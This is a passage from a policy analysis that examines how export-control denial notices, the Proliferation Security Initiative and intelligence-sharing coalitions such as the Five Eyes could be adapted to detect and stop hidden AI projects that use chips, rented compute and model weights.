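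Leaving a supplier out also has a drawback. China has no duty to consult an Australia Group member that has refused a chemical sale, and the refused buyer can turn to Chinese companies next. China applied to join, but according to SIPRI the application stalled over members' concerns about its proliferation record, and China lost interest. Suppliers of AI chips would face the same choice about whether to include any country that makes the chips in quantity and also supports projects the other suppliers fear.

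The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 to coordinate exports of conventional arms and dual-use technology, covers subjects closer to AI but has weaker rules. Russia is a member and China is not. Members should report refusals to export the more sensitive goods within 60 days, and may report other refusals in bulk every six months. When GAO checked, members had met the deadlines about 36 per cent of the time, although the secretariat warned that its database was incomplete. The arrangement has no "no-undercut" rule, so a member may approve a sale that another has refused. Members do report approvals of the more sensitive items, which neither the Australia Group nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group required, but GAO found the reports on chip-making machines too vague to show what the machines could do. The arrangement has still been useful as a place to talk. According to SIPRI, members discussed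 semiconductor controls there that governments later adopted on their own, after the arrangement had failed to agree on several major proposals. American interest has fallen, and in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to the arrangement's meetings.

### A denial notice for chips, cloud access and model weights

Neither group has publicly treated AI projects as something to control. In June 2026 the Australia Group's members discussed AI among other emerging technologies and "noted both its benefits and risks", but their concern was chemical and biological weapons. A year earlier, the Australia Group (2025) had described talks on emerging technology as part of its regular work. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026) summarised the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2023 to 2025 plenaries for a treaty conference and did not mention AI. The Nuclear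 Suppliers Group (2026) highlighted a change to its dual-use list from the 2025 plenary, which concerned turboexpanders, machines that cool gas.

The denial notice would be easiest to adapt to chips, because they are goods that someone has to deliver. Suppose the trading state in the paper mill case had refused a licence for the last of the five film companies. Its notice would give the chip model, the number of chips and their combined performance, along with the company, its owners, the declared use, the freight agent and the delivery address. If the company then approached a supplier in another member state, officials there would know to contact the state that refused the licence.

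The Australia Group's definition would cover that company but not the other four, because they are different consignees, even though all five shared a freight agent and a delivery address. A rule for AI chips should therefore require consultation when the address, the agent or the owner matches, even if the buyer's name does not. This would produce more false alarms, because one freight agent may serve hundreds of honest customers. A match on the agent alone might therefore justify only a quick enquiry.

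Members would also have to agree on when two chips are similar enough. They have disagreed over such measures before. In January 2002 the United States announced that it would allow exports of much faster computers to countries such as China without a licence. The other Wassenaar members agreed to the same limit eight months later, and several of them accused the United States of acting alone. Lists also take time to change. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes agreed changes every year but sends them to the IAEA only every three years, and each government chooses which publication to act on. A list of AI chips updated on that schedule could be a generation or more behind the market.

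Cloud customers rent computing power without anything crossing a border. A government could issue a notice only if it required a licence for large rentals or made providers report the customers they turned away. The notice would need to include the customer's verified identity, the company paying the bill, the type and number of chips requested, and the length of the rental. Based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of an H100's performance, the draft treaty's threshold for a forbidden training run is roughly 280,000 H100-hours. A request near that figure would be worth reporting.

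Such a notice would catch a refused customer who went to a provider in another member state, if it arrived in time. In 2002, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's system took two days on average to distribute a notice, and the mill could finish such a run in less time than that. A cloud notice would have to go out within hours, perhaps before anyone had decided an appeal, so governments would need a quick way to withdraw it if the refusal turned out to be a mistake. Providers might also object to their customers' names reaching countries that host their competitors.

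Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A notice refusing their transfer would identify the model and version, the intended recipient, where the recipient planned to run it, and any test results showing that it was dangerous. Two versions of a model are harder to match than two batches of the same chemical, because even slight further training changes the file's digital fingerprint. The notice could include that fingerprint, but it would identify only exact copies.

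The notice would help mainly when a recipient asked several developers, or one developer's offices in several countries, for the same or a similar model. It would not help recover a stolen copy. If the rules followed the nuclear ones, they would probably not cover published weights at all, because the IAEA guidelines exempt software and technology that anyone may obtain and pass on freely.

Denial notices record only refused licence applications, so they miss projects whose applications were approved and projects that never applied. In the original version of the mill case, the trading state approved all five lots, so it had no refusal to report. A project that uses domestically made chips, chips bought before the controls began, or smuggled chips would not appear in the notices either. Arrangements for stopping goods in transit are meant to catch smuggled chips. The absence of denial notices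 is therefore poor evidence that a country has no dangerous project, especially if the country has its own chip industry.

If governments had reported approvals as well as refusals, a searchable record of licensed sales, with delivery addresses, could have shown 8,000 chips going to the same disused mill. The United States proposed in May 2002 that the Nuclear Suppliers Group start reporting approvals, but members worried about revealing companies' commercial secrets. Chip sellers would presumably have the same worry. Reporting only large orders, and releasing the buyer's name only when two records matched, might reduce it.

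Catch-all controls could reach goods below the licensing threshold, such as older chips or cooling equipment, but officials need a reason to suspect the buyer to use them. That reason will often come from intelligence, and countries differ in how much proof they demand. GAO found that some had to show that an exporter knew for certain about a weapons use, while in the United States suspicion was enough. If chip-supplying states copied the Australia Group's rules, other members would have no duty to consult after a refusal based on such intelligence, and the buyer could place the same order in the next country. A new body such as the proposed AI Compute Suppliers' Group would do better to extend the no-undercut rule to catch-all refusals from the start.

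## How does the Proliferation Security Initiative turn a tip into a stopped shipment?

A government that learns of a suspect shipment asks the state that controls the port, ship or airspace to stop it, and that state acts under its own law. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, the two governments have already promised to help, know which official to call and have had some practice working together. The initiative gives neither government new legal power, and the promises cover only weapons of mass destruction, which excludes nearly everything an AI project buys.

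### What endorsing states promise

The United States, Australia, Japan and eight European countries issued the Statement of Interdiction Principles on 4 September 2003, according to the Acronym Institute's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) Meeting, Paris, September 3-4*. Interdiction means stopping, searching or seizing a shipment on its way to a suspect buyer. Other states join by endorsing the Statement, which is on the Initiative's website (Proliferation Security Initiative, 2018).

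Endorsing states commit to interdicting chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, their delivery systems and related materials. They promise to adopt "streamlined procedures for rapid exchange" of information about suspect activity and to protect any secrets they receive. They also agree to review their laws and strengthen them where necessary.

The most specific promises concern transport. Endorsing states will not carry such cargoes themselves. They will search suspect ships that fly their flag or enter their ports or waters, and inspect suspect cargo that changes ships or planes on their territory. They will make suspect aircraft land for inspection or refuse them passage.

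The targets are "states or non-state actors of proliferation concern", which in practice means whoever the participants involved in a case decide is developing or trading in such weapons. Two governments can therefore act on a suspicion that the other endorsers do not share, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group needs consensus even to add an item to its list.

The initiative's commitments are political and not legally binding, and they apply only as far as national and international law allow. A state asked to let another state search one of its ships only has to "seriously consider" agreeing. It does not have to share any particular report, answer by a deadline or explain a refusal.

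The initiative has lasted 23 years without a treaty, secretariat or budget of its own, and the Statement sets up no shared database of suspects. Twenty-one states, including Russia, send military, police, intelligence, legal and diplomatic specialists to an Operational Experts Group, which plans exercises and acts as a steering committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) notes that early critics doubted whether such an informal effort could last, while others thought the informality was an advantage.

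### From the tip to the cargo

Suppose a Panama-registered container ship is carrying missile parts under a false description, and an intelligence service overhears the seller discussing the shipment. To be useful, the tip has to identify the ship and preferably the container. In *Practicalities of Interdicting WMD—Part 2*, a post about North Korean ports on the blog Arms Control Wonk, Forden (2009) expected that observers would find it very hard to spot weapons-related containers during loading. The ship's known destination might then provide the grounds for a search.

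The service must next release enough of the tip to persuade a state that can act. The Statement refers to requests with "good cause shown" and to ships "reasonably suspected" of carrying weapons cargo, but it defines neither phrase. A tear-line report might give the ship's name, the container number and a sentence about the likely contents. Officials who have to delay a ship and answer to its owner may want more. If the tip came from a third country's service, originator control also requires that country's consent. Endorsers name contact points for interdiction requests, so the requesting state knows which office to contact.

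The legal basis for stopping a shipment depends on where the ship is. A port is the easiest place to act, because the host state can seize cargo that violates its laws. On the high seas, a foreign navy generally needs consent to board from the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Many owners choose a foreign registry for its low taxes and light regulation. Ships on such registries accounted for more than 70 per cent of reported sea shipments of destabilising military equipment, dual-use goods and narcotics over two decades, according to a 2012 SIPRI study cited by the Congressional Research Service.

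The United States has negotiated boarding agreements in advance. It signed eleven between 2004 and 2010, including ones with Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the three largest ship registries by tonnage. An agreement typically gives the flag state two hours to refuse an American request to board. Without one, the ship might reach its destination before diplomats found an official with the authority to consent.

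Government ships, planes and lorries are exempt from interdiction. In the summer of 2002 a Pakistani military transport plane reportedly collected missiles in North Korea, and the initiative would have offered no way to stop it.

Once the ship is within reach, officials look for any lawful reason to search it, much as police might stop a suspect's car for a broken tail-light. A false cargo description or a safety defect could be enough. The Suez Canal is useful because its many regulations give authorities opportunities to delay a ship and find a reason to board it.

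A navy that finds the parts may not be able to seize them, because a boarding agreement may allow only a search. The navy may then have to escort the ship to a port whose laws forbid the cargo. United Nations resolutions can provide the missing authority for particular countries. Resolution 1874, for example, set out procedures for interdicting weapons cargo to and from North Korea. The broader Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to control weapons-related goods, but the Security Council removed the word "interdict" from the draft after China objected.

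The original source is at risk throughout. The Statement of Interdiction Principles commits governments to protecting one another's secrets, but it has no rule for cases where the cargo's owner goes to court to find out why officials chose that container. An inspector who can point to a real defect need not mention an intercept. The seller may still work out that someone was listening, especially if the ship changed course to reach the inspectors.

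### The *So San* and the *BBC China*

On 9 December 2002, the Spanish frigate *Navarra* stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea after a tip from American intelligence. The boarding party found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles with conventional warheads under sacks of cement, along with 23 containers of nitric acid for the rocket engines. These details come from *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström, 2005), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

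Accounts differ on the ship's nationality. The Congressional Research Service calls it North Korean-flagged but says the boarding was legal because North Korea's registry contained no ship of that name. According to Ahlström, the ship was on Cambodia's registry, and sources disagree about whether it was flying Cambodia's flag. The Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative* describes it as flagless. The confusion helped the Spanish because a ship with no valid flag has no flag state whose consent is needed for a boarding.

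Yemen said it had bought the missiles, and neither Spain nor the United States had legal grounds to keep them. The ship was released after Yemen reportedly promised not to pass the missiles on or buy more from North Korea. The buyer received the missiles even though the tip was accurate, the navy was in the right place and the search succeeded.

The failure helped prompt the initiative, which President George W. Bush announced less than six months later. But the Congressional Research Service is not sure the initiative would have changed the outcome. No provision of the Statement would have made Yemen's purchase illegal.

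In October 2003 the German-owned ship *BBC China* was carrying Malaysian-made parts for uranium centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. After it passed through the Suez Canal, the United States reportedly asked the owner to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where inspectors found the parts. Because the owner cooperated, no one had to board the ship at sea.

Some members of the Bush administration presented the case as a success for the initiative. Germany and Italy had helped found it and had issued the Statement with the United States a month before. But John Wolf, then an assistant secretary of state, told *Arms Control Today* that the operation was "separate" from the initiative. It was reportedly part of an intelligence operation against the network of the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan, timed to encourage Libya to disarm.

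Wolf's account deserves more weight than the administration's claim because he was giving up credit that his own government wanted. The initiative may still have helped a little if recent meetings made officials in the three countries respond more readily, but no public evidence shows that they did. If Wolf was right, the best-known success came from an intelligence operation that had already uncovered the shipment, a cooperative shipowner and a willing port state. A coalition could still usefully copy those conditions.

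### Results nobody can count

American officials later claimed many more successes. In 2005 Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, credited the initiative with 11 interdictions in nine months. In 2006 Robert Joseph, another senior official, said it had played a key role in stopping more than 30 shipments, including exports to Iran's missile programme. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how much the initiative had contributed, since governments were already interdicting weapons cargoes before 2003. More seizures could also mean that intelligence had improved or that smuggling had increased.

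GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012) reported that officials saw the initiative as building the capacity to interdict, with carrying out interdictions beyond its scope. They said they could not credit successful interdictions to it. By that definition, Rice and Joseph were counting interdictions that the initiative does not carry out, and the argument over the *BBC China* cannot be settled.

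The auditors could count the initiative's activities, but these counts don't show whether a suspect container is more likely to be found. American agencies took part in 22 meetings, exercises and workshops between the 2009 and 2011 fiscal years, and the FBI's goal was to take part in at least one exercise a year. The number of endorsing countries rose from 93 in 2008 to 98 in 2012. The State Department missed its 2009 target of 100 endorsing countries and set no target for 2010 or 2011.

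The initiative's contacts did have some practical use. When the FBI lacked money for training that Colombia's police had requested, it used those contacts to connect the police with Spanish officials who had already scheduled a suitable course. The initiative also cost little. The Pentagon attributed about $519,000 of one year's spending to it, not counting salaries and ship fuel.

Critics object that secrecy makes it impossible to judge the initiative. Governments often conceal interdictions and how they carried them out, so outsiders see only the successes that officials choose to announce. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Calls for Revamped PSI* contrasted the claimed successes with the agencies' failure to set up the performance indicators Congress had asked for.

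The State Department replied that the initiative "does not lend itself" to data that would give a reasonable picture of results. It argued that members have very different capabilities and that an informal group should not grade them. Officials also said the number of interdictions could change for good or bad reasons, such as a better capacity to interdict or a failure to deter smugglers. GAO accepted that measurement was difficult but proposed tracking a sequence of smaller effects, from how many officials a workshop trained to what they learned and whether their country then changed its laws. The Pentagon agreed to try, while the State Department rejected the recommendation.

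GAO has the stronger argument. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the details of a case, but a government can still record how many endorsers have strengthened their laws or how long a contact point takes to answer a request. Auditors can also read secret files. GAO noted in 2008 that its first review of the initiative, in 2006, was a classified report.

### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025 the Proliferation Security Initiative had 116 endorsing states, up from 105 and the Holy See in 2018. China, Pakistan and South Africa were still outside it in 2018, and India had attended exercises only as an observer. The initiative's *APER Joint Statement* (2025) describes that year's main Asia-Pacific exercise, Pacific Shield 25, which brought experts from 26 countries to Tokyo from 2 to 4 December.

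Pacific Shield 25 began with a tabletop exercise on a hypothetical case. Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces then held drills off the Boso Peninsula, and Japan's coast guard, customs service, police and foreign ministry rehearsed a port operation in Tokyo Bay. According to VOVWORLD's *Japan to host “Pacific Shield 25”*, the Operational Experts Group was due to meet in Tokyo the next day. Six countries take turns hosting these exercises and have held one every year since 2014 except 2020.

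New Zealand hosted Exercise Maru in Auckland in November 2026. Its foreign ministry led the exercise, and the maritime regulator, Maritime NZ, ran the port security part with customs, the armed forces and the port company. Maritime NZ's *Keeping our ports secure* (2026) explains that customs deals with the cargo, the armed forces supply military capability, and the port applies its approved security plan. A foreign tip about one container could involve all of them within hours, so it helps if they have already met. Maritime NZ called the system strong and well tested, but did not say how long any step took or whether anything went wrong.

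### Chips in transit

The Statement does not cover AI chips as such. They might count as "related materials" if the buyer were using them to design nuclear warheads, but a project that worries governments only because of the AI it may produce falls outside the text. A coalition could write a similar statement for AI and, as in the original, let the participants in each case decide who is of concern. The new statement would have less legal support. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and Resolution 1540 requires every state to control the trade in weapons materials, but no comparable worldwide rule restricts chips.

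The initiative's informality could help AI counterproliferation. Taiwan, which has the most advanced chip factories, has taken part in weapons interdictions even though it is not listed as an endorser. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, all important trading hubs, have endorsed the Statement and so already have officials who know the procedure.

In the paper mill case, suppose that four of the five lots have reached the mill and the last 1,600 chips are on a cargo plane that is due to stop at an airport in a fourth country. The banking state's intercept links the freight agent to the mill, and the allies want the airport to hold the crates.

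The first difficulty is time, because a plane may be on the ground for only an hour or two, whereas a ship may be at sea for weeks. The boarding agreements don't help, because they apply to ships. Even the 24 hours that American agencies allow one another for an urgent release request would be too long, so the banking state would have to agree beforehand that certain details, such as a flight and a waybill number, could go straight to customs. Unusual activity would also be harder to notice at a busy cargo airport than in North Korea, where, according to Forden, only a couple of ports seemed to handle large ocean-going ships.

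The legal basis for stopping the shipment is weak too, because the chips have a valid export licence and the film company named on it exists. The airport state might find a false statement about the end use, but that is hard to prove by inspecting the crate. The trading state could help by suspending the licence and asking for the goods back, if its law allows this.

A search would find only the chips listed in the paperwork. Missiles under cement sacks confirmed the tip about the *So San*, and centrifuge parts have few innocent uses, but an H100 looks the same whether it will render films or train a forbidden model. The evidence is in the connections between the buyers, the agent and the mill, which inspectors at the airport cannot see by opening a box.

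The owner would then demand the chips back, as Yemen did with its missiles, and might win. If the suspicion proved wrong, a government could face a large compensation claim for holding expensive chips for months while newer models came out. Smugglers who misdeclare their cargo, as some chip smugglers have, are easier to deal with because the false declaration is itself an offence.

Even a successful seizure might achieve little. A weapons programme may stall because it lacks one part it cannot make, but AI chips are largely interchangeable. Without the last lot, the mill could still use the 6,400 chips it already has to reach the draft treaty's limit in a little under two days, instead of a day and a half. Holding that lot would be worthwhile mainly if it gave the hydropower state time to visit the mill, or if allies had recognised the pattern at the first delivery.

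### Weights, code and rented compute

Interdiction works by keeping an object from its buyer. Model weights and code are files, so a seller can send them over a network, keep the originals and send them again. An inspector might find weights on a hard drive in someone's luggage, but only with a very precise tip, and the buyer could ask for another copy the same day. The Statement's specific actions deal with ships, aircraft and other transport, so none of them applies to a transfer over a network.

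Members know about the general problem of intangible technology transfer. The Congressional Research Service mentioned discussions of it in 2018, and in December 2025 the Proliferation Security Initiative listed it, along with finance through cryptocurrency, among the practices members needed to address. Neither document describes a procedure for stopping such a transfer, and the live parts of the 2025 exercise took place at sea and in port.

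Rented compute is more promising, because the chips stay in a building under some government's jurisdiction, which puts that government in much the same position as a port state. Allies could adapt the boarding agreement to cloud services. One government would name a suspect account, and the provider's government would have two hours to refuse. If it didn't refuse, the provider would pause the work. A mistaken pause would do less harm than a mistaken seizure, since the customer could usually resume from the last saved version of the model.

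Such an agreement would need a law that lets the government order a provider to stop serving a customer who may have broken no rule. In 2004 Bush proposed extending the initiative beyond shipments to closing facilities, seizing materials and freezing assets, which would have brought it closer to cutting off a customer. The Congressional Research Service noted that goods with both civilian and weapons uses complicate those steps. Nearly all rented compute has civilian uses, so a request to cut off a customer would depend even more on intelligence about that customer. The provider's government would have two hours to decide whether to believe that intelligence.

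## Which countries would share intelligence on AI projects?

The Five Eyes have the most experience sharing intelligence, but other countries hold many of the records that could expose an AI project. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands can see who is ordering chips or equipping chip factories, and trading hubs such as Singapore can see where the hardware goes next. Several of these governments would have reasons to help, but they could lose trade with China if they did.

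### Who holds the useful knowledge

According to Zelikow and colleagues, six places dominate the supply of AI hardware outside China: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Of the six, only the United States belongs to the Five Eyes.

Chipmakers in Taiwan produce most of the world's advanced AI chips, so they know how many a designer such as Nvidia has ordered. They usually don't know who the final buyer is, but the Taiwanese companies that build the chips into servers may. South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need, so a large order from an unfamiliar chip designer could be an early sign that someone is developing a new source of chips.

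The Netherlands and Japan could help find AI projects that denial notices miss because they use domestically made chips. The Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies supply other chipmaking tools and chemicals. Chip factories get parts and repairs from these suppliers, so service records may show which factories are busy or expanding. The records would show how many chips a country could make, but not how the chips were used.

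Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates may have information that exporters lack, because an exporter's records usually end at the delivery address. If a buyer in one of these countries sends the chips on to another country, the customs office there may be the only one with records of both shipments. If the chips stay, the host government can send an inspector to count them and look up who rents the building and how much power it uses.

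In countries with leading AI developers, companies hold another kind of evidence. A developer may notice that someone is trying to steal its model or hire away a whole team, and a cloud company knows who rents its chips. Most of this information is in the United States, though France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere. A government learns of it only if the company volunteers it or the law requires disclosure.

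The Five Eyes are strongest at collecting intelligence. Their signals intelligence may provide information on a project even if it buys nothing abroad and employs only citizens of its own country. Israel and France also have capable services, and Japan and South Korea are well placed to watch China and North Korea. But there is too little public evidence to rank any of them on gathering intelligence about AI projects.

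In the paper mill case, none of the three states with a fragment would have to be in the Five Eyes.

### A small coalition and a larger suppliers' group

Zelikow and colleagues propose one group for secret work and another for controlling the supply chain. The smaller group, a coalition for AI defence, would grow out of the British and American AI safety institutes. These government bodies test advanced models, and by late 2024 they had begun to examine models from three leading companies before release.

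The coalition would assess threats from advanced AI and prepare countermeasures. Some of its staff would deliberately build and test models that could do terrible harm. This is partly an intelligence task, because building such a model may reveal signs that someone else is building one. Analysts could then tell the agencies that collect intelligence what to look for. Private companies would do most of the technical work, so an intermediary between them and the governments would have to protect their trade secrets.

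The proposal starts with Britain and America because the AI companies, their employees and the leading scientists are there. It says that extending the arrangement to the Five Eyes "should not be an automatic reflex", since that alliance grew out of wartime cooperation on signals intelligence. It would consider other allies on their merits, and predicted that how to approach them would be among the hardest decisions of 2025.

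Their historical comparison is the argument over sharing nuclear secrets between 1942 and 1963. Britain and the United States worked closely during the war, then fell out over nuclear cooperation and later restored it. President Eisenhower moved towards sharing more with allies, and President Kennedy drew back. The events of 1946 support their warning about the Five Eyes. Washington signed the UKUSA Agreement that year, but Congress also passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, so trust over intercepts did not extend to a technology the United States wanted to keep for itself.

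The larger group would be an AI Compute Suppliers' Group, which is possible because only a few places control the hardware. Zelikow and colleagues compare it to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 offer to help countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses. In the AI version, the leading producers would share the benefits of safe AI systems with countries that agreed to safeguards on their own AI activities. Export controls on hardware or limits on cloud computing might enforce the bargain. Zelikow and colleagues think the idea is worth considering but do not endorse it, because governments have not yet settled their relations with the companies that control the technology.

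The suppliers' group looks more useful than the small coalition for finding hidden projects. Testers in London and Washington may know best what a dangerous model can do, but they won't see a container change hands in a foreign port. The Atoms for Peace bargain would also give a host country such as Malaysia a reason to join, since it would get access to AI systems in return for reports on its data centres. However, Zelikow and colleagues would welcome China into the suppliers' group if it set up its own AI safety institute. Members would then have to assume that the Chinese government read whatever they circulated, as it already reads denial notices in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

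### The case for starting with the Five Eyes

The Five Eyes already have the cleared staff, secure lines and common rules for handling secrets that a new coalition would need before anyone could send it an intercept. Their governments also know from experience how carefully each partner protects the reports it receives, while a new member can't prove in advance that it will be careful.

The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement that Australia and Britain, both members of the alliance, signed in May 2026. It links the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, with an Australian counterpart that was still being set up. The two institutes aim to exchange information on emerging AI capabilities and risks, and on the best ways to test AI systems. ADS Advance's *UK and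 Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) reports that the agreement also covers joint research and possible staff exchanges. Neither account mentions secret intelligence or projects in other countries.

A similar agreement, the Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, says the two countries may exchange the information they need for the work, but it does not authorise them to share classified information. An Australian tester could use it to explain a new way of measuring a model's hacking skills, but an intercept about the mill would have to be shared through another channel.

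When Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026, they promised to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They also plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and emerging risks, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement does not define "sensitive reporting", which could mean intelligence on a foreign project, reports of an accident at a British or Canadian company, or both.

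The partnership is the clearest public sign that governments want to connect their AI testers to the alliance's secret channels. This would be valuable because an intelligence officer may not recognise what a captured test result means, and a tester may never see the intercept that makes a model worth examining. But each agreement covers only two countries, so if Canada sends Britain a report, Australia doesn't automatically get it. Neither the United States nor New Zealand is a party to any of these three agreements.

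Zelikow and colleagues object only to extending the coalition by habit, so their warning does not rule out starting with the Five Eyes. They also think the alliance offers useful lessons in building trust across borders and in cooperating on security and counterintelligence. The five should probably use the alliance's channels for secret material and make narrower arrangements with the states that hold trade and licensing records. Singapore, for example, could answer a question about one freight agent without joining a signals intelligence alliance. But such a partner might want something in return, and the five would reveal whom they suspected by asking.

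### Pax Silica and the Paris Declaration

The existing supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica, is American-led and mainly economic. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to strengthen cooperation on the minerals, chips, energy and infrastructure behind AI, and its second summit was in June 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries as members, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Critics complain that the coalition is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

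On 15 November 2026, ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Besides the United States and Britain, they were Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel and two Gulf states, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives a detailed account of the text. The signatories agreed on two broad categories to protect:

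- sensitive technologies, including goods, software, materials and know-how that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage
- critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and the digital systems that coordinate transport

They called for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposed five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience and another on secure hubs for the supply chain. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the commitment as political cooperation without the legal obligations of a treaty.

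Neither account mentions sharing intelligence. A press summary could omit a minor clause, but a promise to pool intelligence would be hard to overlook in a declaration on security. The signatories also defined what they want to protect in terms of technology and did not specify which AI projects they consider dangerous. A project that stole a signatory's chip designs would plainly concern them, but one that used only its own country's chips and engineers might not.

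A related American plan comes closer to pooling evidence. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids to build Silicon Highway, a cargo-checking system that would begin in Panama. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use AI to pick out risky shipments. Approved shippers would get faster processing. Such software might have detected that five film companies used the same agent and delivery address, if their shipments passed through a participating country. The department proposed to spend up to $50 million, but by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed that anyone had won the contract or that work had begun.

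Six days before the San Francisco signing, a different set of governments made more specific promises about warnings in the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. The nine government signatories are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, but the American government did not.

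The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, commits its signatories to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI systems and other signs of coming harm. This information could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

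These promises are useful when a developer is losing control of its own system, since the company and its government may both have signed. They are much less useful against a hidden project, because its developers will not report it. Some commitments are also tentative. For example, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover.

The table compares membership of the two declarations and the Five Eyes with what some of the most important governments could contribute.

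| Government | What it could contribute | Five Eyes | San Francisco Declaration | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Collection, developers, cloud records, chip design | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Collection, model testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Collection, a developer, model testing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Australia | Collection, a new testing institute | Yes | Yes | No |
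| New Zealand | Collection | Yes | No | No |
| Taiwan | Chip and server production | No | No | No |
| Netherlands | Chip-making tools | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | Tools, chemicals, regional collection | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Memory chips, regional collection | No | Yes | No |
| Israel | Chip technology, collection | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Trade and customs records | No | Yes | No |
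| United Arab Emirates | Trade and data-centre records | No | Yes | No |
| Malaysia | Trade and data-centre records | No | No | No |
| France | A developer, collection | No | No | Yes |

Only Britain and Japan signed both declarations. The San Francisco group includes four of the six main hardware suppliers, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. Taiwan's absence is the most serious gap, although Bean counts it in the wider Pax Silica. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so including it in any formal intelligence-sharing arrangement would be controversial. It could still help informally, as it has with weapons interdictions.

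### Why a government might help or hold back

The simplest motive for sharing intelligence is fear of the project, which depends on who is running it. Japan has more reason than the United Arab Emirates to worry about a Chinese military programme, but both would probably want to stop a criminal group building tools to attack banks. A coalition against private groups could therefore be much broader than one against a rival state.

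The San Francisco signatories have mixed motives. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that they had China in mind and feared that hostile actors would obtain key technologies. But the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the initiative as a coalition to compete with China over AI supply chains. A partner that is asked for information about a Chinese company may wonder whether the request is meant to prevent a danger or help an American competitor. The founders of the UKUSA Agreement tried to address a similar suspicion by restricting commercial use of their intercepts.

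Many governments also depend on American technology. The United Arab Emirates needs American chips to fill its planned data centres, and Washington could make reporting a condition of the export licences. The UAE would then probably answer Washington's questions, but it might not volunteer tips about suspicious activity at its ports, which investigations often need. A government that reports smuggling also admits that its own controls failed, and it may fear losing access to chips. The United States would get more candid reports if it promised not to punish governments that came forward early.

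Trade with China gives South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan a reason not to share intelligence. South Korean chip makers have factories there, and Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have sold heavily to Chinese customers. If China learned that a supplier's repair records had helped an American investigation, it could shut that supplier out or retaliate against its country. One way to retaliate would be to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, because China controls much of the world's supply. Jiji Press reported that the United States was still complaining about Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports days before a summit between the two countries.

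Exporting governments may therefore prefer to share intelligence quietly and avoid public declarations. The Netherlands may be an example, since it signed in Paris but not in San Francisco, though it could have had other reasons. The signatures are a poor guide to who already passes information to whom.

Some governments want a say in how others handle AI. Canada, for example, is outside Pax Silica but has been active elsewhere. According to the Cabinet Office, a Canadian minister convened like-minded ministers on AI safety in September 2026, and three days later the prime minister signed an international call for control of frontier models. Sharing useful intelligence could give a country with less computing power than the United States influence over which projects the allies treat as dangerous and how they respond. Such countries would have little reason to volunteer more if the coalition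 took their information but kept those decisions in Washington.

### China's objection to exclusive groups

China objects to the San Francisco Declaration on principle. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, whether the declaration would affect the coming summit with the United States. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that Mao called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. Mao added that all parties should work together on developing and governing AI.

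*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain. It argued that AI depends on open-source software, hardware from many countries and varied markets, so excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and take business away from the signatories' own companies. It gave no figures, but some extra cost is likely because a country that wants to rely less on one supplier has to pay for another.

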